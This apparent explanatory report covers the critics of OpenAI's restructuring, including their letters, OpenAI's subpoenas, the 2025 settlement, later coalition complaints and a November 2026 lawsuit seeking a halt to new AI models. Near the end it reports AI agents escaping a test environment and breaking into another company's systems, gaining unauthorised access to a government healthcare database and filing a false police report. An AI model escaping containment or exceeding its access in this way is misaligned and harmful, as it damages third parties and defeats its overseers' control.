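| What does the nonprofit's operating agreement with the for-profit company contain? | Not For Private Gain |

More than 100 people and organizations signed. Encode (2025) counts over 50 professors, nine former OpenAI staff and dozens of nonprofits among them. Hinton, Hart, Lessig and Russell signed again, and new signatories included Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the actor Stephen Fry. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, also signed, as did the San Francisco Foundation, which had not signed Not For Private Gain's letter in April.

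The questions are mostly about control. Two of them, on profit caps and on the directors' financial interests, concern money, but neither covers valuing the charity's assets or giving them to independent charities, which had been the coalition's central demand. The coalition may have dropped this because OpenAI was no longer openly proposing to buy the nonprofit out. Asking questions also made an alliance easier, because groups that disagreed about whether control could be sold could all agree that the public should know what was happening to it.

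OpenAI is not known to have answered the letter. Its lawyers had already addressed parts of the first two questions in May, when they told Bonta that the nonprofit could dismiss the new company's directors, but that those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

### The subpoenas

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, all as part of its litigation with Musk. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and in an American civil case a party's lawyers can usually issue one without asking the judge first. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names LASST among the seven, along with Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute. The Midas Project also received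 a subpoena.

In early August, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin two subpoenas at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, one for Encode and one for him personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #15*.

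OpenAI asked for much more than this. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin's account that OpenAI demanded his communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, California's AI safety bill. Futurism quotes Johnston telling an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". OpenAI also asked him about congressional offices and potential investors. Much less is public about its demands on LASST.

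Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding, which is a reasonable description of some of the requests. Encode had filed a brief, written with LASST's help, supporting part of Musk's motion, so OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk had paid for their work. The coalition had relied on Musk's bid to set its minimum price, and in January it had called the arguments in his lawsuit persuasive. But a state bill on safety disclosures had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk in its early years. Requests for private conversations with legislators and former employees look more like an attempt to find out what the critics were doing, or to make them stop. Just answering such a demand is a serious burden for a group as small as the Midas Project.

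### Was Musk behind the critics?

All the main groups denied being backed by OpenAI's competitors. Not For Private Gain said in May that it had received no money from competitors, including Musk, and that none of its signatories worked for one. The OpenAI Files said it had taken no funding or help "of any kind" from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google or Microsoft. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had taken an interest because OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history.

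The available information about their funders is consistent with these denials but cannot prove them. LASST, Encode and the Midas Project had all received grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the coalition included several foundations with their own money. None of these groups has named Musk or one of his companies as a funder, but none has published a complete list of its donors. OpenAI was right that the critics worked together, but it had no public evidence that they worked with Musk.

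LASST's discovery about xAI hurt Musk somewhat, which makes it better evidence of the group's independence from him than a denial. It showed that he had let his own company drop its public commitment while accusing OpenAI of abandoning one. Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which follows a CNBC report, dates the end of that status to May 2024. A year later, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation.

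OpenAI's lawyers had missed this, and their May 2025 letter to Bonta also described xAI as "a Nevada-incorporated PBC". LASST had found and published information that was useful to OpenAI in its fight with Musk.

LASST's own reason for publicizing the discovery was to show that incorporating as a public benefit corporation is not a robust way to make AI companies safe. That lesson applies only partly to OpenAI, whose lawyers had promised that the nonprofit would have to approve any change to the mission. The discovery doesn't directly show who funds LASST, but LASST has opposed Musk again since then. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) records that LASST led 28 scholars and civil society groups in a 2026 amicus brief against xAI, which was trying to overturn a California law, defended by Bonta, on disclosing training data.

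## Did the critics agree about the settlement, and what have they done since?

The critics agreed that the October 2025 settlement was better than OpenAI's December 2024 plan. They disagreed about whether the attorneys general should have accepted it, mainly because each group judged the settlement against what that group had asked for.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings set 20 conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The most important one for the critics concerns safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand safety measures or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would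 allow the release.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Shareholders can do so too by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

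The main loss concerned AGI, which the nonprofit was originally going to govern and Microsoft's license excluded. Now the PBC can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights run until 2032. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Term | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
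| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | Minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safer project | Yes | No by default | Yes, through the Charter |

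The PBC has adopted the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise in the last row doesn't legally bind the PBC, because it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

The attorneys general also kept part of their authority. It covers less of the business than before, but they may now use it more often. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet them at least once a quarter. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights, and pay for any experts they hire to examine the transaction.

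### How each group judged the deal

In November 2025, Hedley, Whitmer, Vivian Dong of LASST and Encode's Nathan Calvin called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. These judgments are consistent because they compare the outcome with different baselines. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the deal was certainly better than the December plan but harder to call great when compared with the old structure, and described it as "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

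This verdict follows from their letter of May 2025, which accepted that a PBC might work if its directors owed their first duty to the mission and someone could enforce that duty. The settlement met these conditions for safety and security but not for other decisions. They give the example of lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission.

The signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would use its new powers. With one exception, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, and they owed different duties on each. The signatories warned that if most of these directors ended up loyal to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless".

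They also worried about the warrant, which rewards very fast growth in the company's value and so gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. California's agreement forbids the SSC from considering financial implications or market timing, but it would be hard to prove that a committee member had done so.

The Midas Project was much harsher, especially about money. OpenAI's chair called the Foundation "one of the best resourced philanthropic organizations ever" in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The Midas Project replied that it may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", in a statement that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. It argued that the old profit caps had already entitled the nonprofit to most of OpenAI's future profits, so accepting 26% meant giving up tens or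 hundreds of billions of dollars.

Whether this is right depends on how well OpenAI does. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps would let investors take about $272 billion. If his figure is correct, and we ignore the nonprofit's small share below the caps, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the old terms if OpenAI eventually pays its owners $300 billion, and gets $78 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion instead of the $728 billion it would have received under the old terms. The two arrangements give it the same amount at a payout of about $370 billion.

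So the nonprofit gave up most of the reward for extreme success in return for a better share of moderate success. Levine's figure is probably too low, because thezvi thought so at the time and OpenAI has since raised more money. A higher figure would narrow the gap. But OpenAI had told the public to expect extreme success, and if it was right, the Midas Project's complaint is correct.

The complaint also fits the group's earlier campaign to keep the profit caps. In June 2025, Johnston warned that people might be "deprived of a slice of the future" (quoted in Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Not For Private Gain shared the concern but put less weight on it. It thought the new stake was unlikely to match the old one, but that a full assessment was impossible while OpenAI kept the terms of the warrant and the old caps private.

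EyesOnOpenAI commended Bonta for listening and for showing commitment to enforcing directors' duties, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, but it still objected to the nonprofit's lack of independence and to how OpenAI's assets were valued. Individual members were blunter. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the overlapping boards, and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said nothing suggested that "anything meaningful has changed" (Johnson and Sumagaysay, in *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California*).

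The coalition had asked for a fair valuation and for independent control of the assets. It didn't get independent control, because the larger stake went to the same board the coalition distrusted. Whether the valuation was fair is harder to judge. Jennings's office had hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, and 80,000 Hours reports that the attorneys general's advisers confirmed the deal was fair to the nonprofit. But her announcement included none of Moelis's figures, so the coalition had little to check.

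Public Citizen, a national consumer-advocacy group, rejected the deal outright, calling the new structure "impermissible" on the day of the settlement. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, said that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooked the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but Altman's quick return supports Weissman's larger point.

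Public Citizen, Weissman's group, had taken this position before the settlement. Its *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity* called for any payment for the conversion to go to an independent charity, not to OpenAI's own nonprofit. A bigger stake for the Foundation would therefore not have satisfied the group, because the money would still have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit.

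Some of the former employees were also unconvinced. Steven Adler, who had signed both the April letter and the brief that the judge refused, told Johnson and Sumagaysay that the SSC needed more independence. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the settlement "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The description is odd, because Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for more than a year.

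Not For Private Gain and Public Citizen disagreed mainly about whether the Foundation's directors could be trusted to use their powers. Not For Private Gain was willing to wait and see, while Public Citizen thought the board's record already showed that they couldn't be trusted. Not For Private Gain's view is easier to defend on safety, because the SSC's power to halt releases is now explicit and its members have a clear duty to ignore profit. Public Citizen and the coalition have the better argument on money, because the same board had just accepted terms that were probably worse for the charity if OpenAI does as well as it expects.

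### How much credit can the critics claim?

The critics did not start the official scrutiny in Delaware. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its plan and Encode announced its brief. According to The Markup (2025), Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was in talks with California's attorney general. LASST, Encode and the coalition published their objections later. Public Citizen has a better claim to have been early, since it had already raised its concerns with both attorneys general by the day OpenAI confirmed its plan.

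Several parties have claimed credit for OpenAI's May 2025 reversal. Jennings's office attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and so led OpenAI to back down. Both accounts could be partly true.

OpenAI also had its own reason to strengthen the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, two months before the April letter, that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to defend against Musk's takeover bid. The power to appoint and dismiss directors may therefore have begun as a way to protect the company's management, though it looks like a concession to the critics.

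Whitmer's own claim is modest. He told 80,000 Hours that outside advocacy put "wind at their back", meaning that it helped the attorneys general stand up to a rich opponent. This seems plausible, because an elected official can more easily resist a large local employer when Nobel laureates, law professors and dozens of California charities are publicly asking them to.

The wording of the settlement offers a little more evidence. Jennings's office announced it with a promise of the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission, and primacy over profit was what Whitmer and his colleagues had most wanted. However, her office says she had focused on primacy since her review began, before any of them wrote to her. Her office gave that account after the settlement, and officials like to present an outcome as what they wanted all along. But lawyers also commonly use "primacy" when discussing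 a charity's purpose, so the word proves little either way.

The critics probably had the most influence between May and October 2025. In May, OpenAI proposed a PBC whose directors would balance the mission against profit. By October, it had accepted a duty, written into the certificate of incorporation, to consider only the mission on safety. Not For Private Gain had asked for such a duty in the certificate. The attorneys general had also secured the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got". Even thezvi, who considers the deal a theft, thought it plausible that without pressure the conditions would have had "no teeth at all".

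The two offices had their own lawyers, though, and might have reached the same terms on their own. Outsiders can't tell which conditions came from the critics, and the offices' staff may not know either.

### The five indicators

In November 2025, Hedley, LASST and Encode named five things to watch over the next year to see whether OpenAI was treating the new structure as a way to serve its mission. The settlement requires some of this but leaves much to OpenAI's goodwill.

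| Indicator | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards take their separate duties seriously | Annual training on those duties |
| The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise | A second director who is not on the PBC's board within one year, but no particular expertise |
| The nonprofit appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | Nothing specific |
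| The SSC gets full-time staff and outside experts | Access to the PBC's employees and support, but no dedicated staff |
| OpenAI tells the public more | An annual report on progress toward the mission |

On the last point, they wanted OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant, any plans for carrying out the stop-and-assist promise, and a private document from September 2024 about the SSC's responsibilities. They also wanted the nonprofit's chief executive to be someone other than Altman.

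It is unclear how many of the five OpenAI had met by late 2026. The easiest to check is the appointment of the second director, which was due by 28 October 2026, but meeting that deadline would not show that the new director had the expertise the critics wanted. When Whitmer spoke to 80,000 Hours in November 2025, the SSC consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. He said leaving the work to them alone would be "a big failure mode".

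The committee's usefulness became a more urgent question in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would not resume without additional safeguards. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the pause as the company's decision and does not mention the SSC. The committee may have been closely involved or not involved at all. The critics had wanted the public to know more about decisions like this.

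### The coalition's letters of 2026

EyesOnOpenAI went back to Bonta during the *Musk v. Altman* trial. In a letter announced on 6 May 2026, it asked him to revisit the settlement in light of evidence from the case, as reported in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had their own gain in mind when they considered its structure. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

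The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest. It had made largely the same demands in 2025, but it now had evidence from a trial to support them, and a public offering would make a low valuation harder to correct.

Musk lost later that month because he had sued too late, so the case did not resolve whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The evidence was still useful to other critics, including a coalition that had denied any connection with him for much of 2025.

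The following week EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta again, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing hardware and infrastructure from the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras listed Altman, Greg Brockman, the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever among its investors. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, and compel OpenAI to hand over documents about the conflicts of interest.

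The complaint is more specific than the coalition's earlier ones, and Bonta can check it. Owning shares in a supplier does not by itself show wrongdoing. California law has a procedure for approving transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest, and the important question is whether OpenAI followed it. The complaint also bears on safety, because D'Angelo is one of the four members of the SSC. A director with money in a company that sells computing hardware to OpenAI may have a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

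### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Whitmer is among their lawyers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists LASST as his organization.

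The advocacy groups want a judge to stop the AI companies they are suing from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. This goes far beyond anything LASST sought from OpenAI in 2025, when it was trying to hold one charity to its legal duties.

The legal basis is also different. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the public at large. To show that they were injured themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms threatened by the companies' models. The new suit is an attempt to get around a problem the critics faced in 2025, when they had to persuade two attorneys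 general because they had no obvious way to sue OpenAI themselves.

Much of the complaint, like Encode's 2024 brief, relies on AI companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

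But the plaintiffs have evidence that Encode did not have in 2024. The complaint begins with the July escape, which OpenAI did not discover until days later. It then describes AI agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents support the claim of present harm, which statements about future extinction could not establish alone.

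The suit still looks difficult to win. A judge could accept that the companies caused these incidents but order compensation or better containment instead of a halt to all new models. The judge might also think that a decision with such large economic consequences belongs to legislators. State governments have asked for less. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states later sued to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court could justify either order more easily, because it would leave OpenAI a way to continue.

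One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose authority LASST had fought to preserve. A year earlier, Whitmer had seen "a real opportunity for this to go well" if the boards did their job. The plaintiffs treat the Foundation as part of the problem, although LASST is acting as their counsel and its own position may not match theirs in every respect. Suing the Foundation along with the company is more consistent for Public Citizen, which had called the nonprofit's control illusory from the start.

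Encode, the Midas Project, the Tech Oversight Project, the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity are not plaintiffs, and neither are the former employees who had campaigned with LASST. This does not mean they oppose the suit, since some may not have been asked to join and others may have preferred to work on legislation. The California coalition would have had a particular reason to hesitate, because it wants the charity's stake, which it valued at no less than $180 billion in May 2026, transferred to independent control, and a court order against new models would probably make that stake worth much less.
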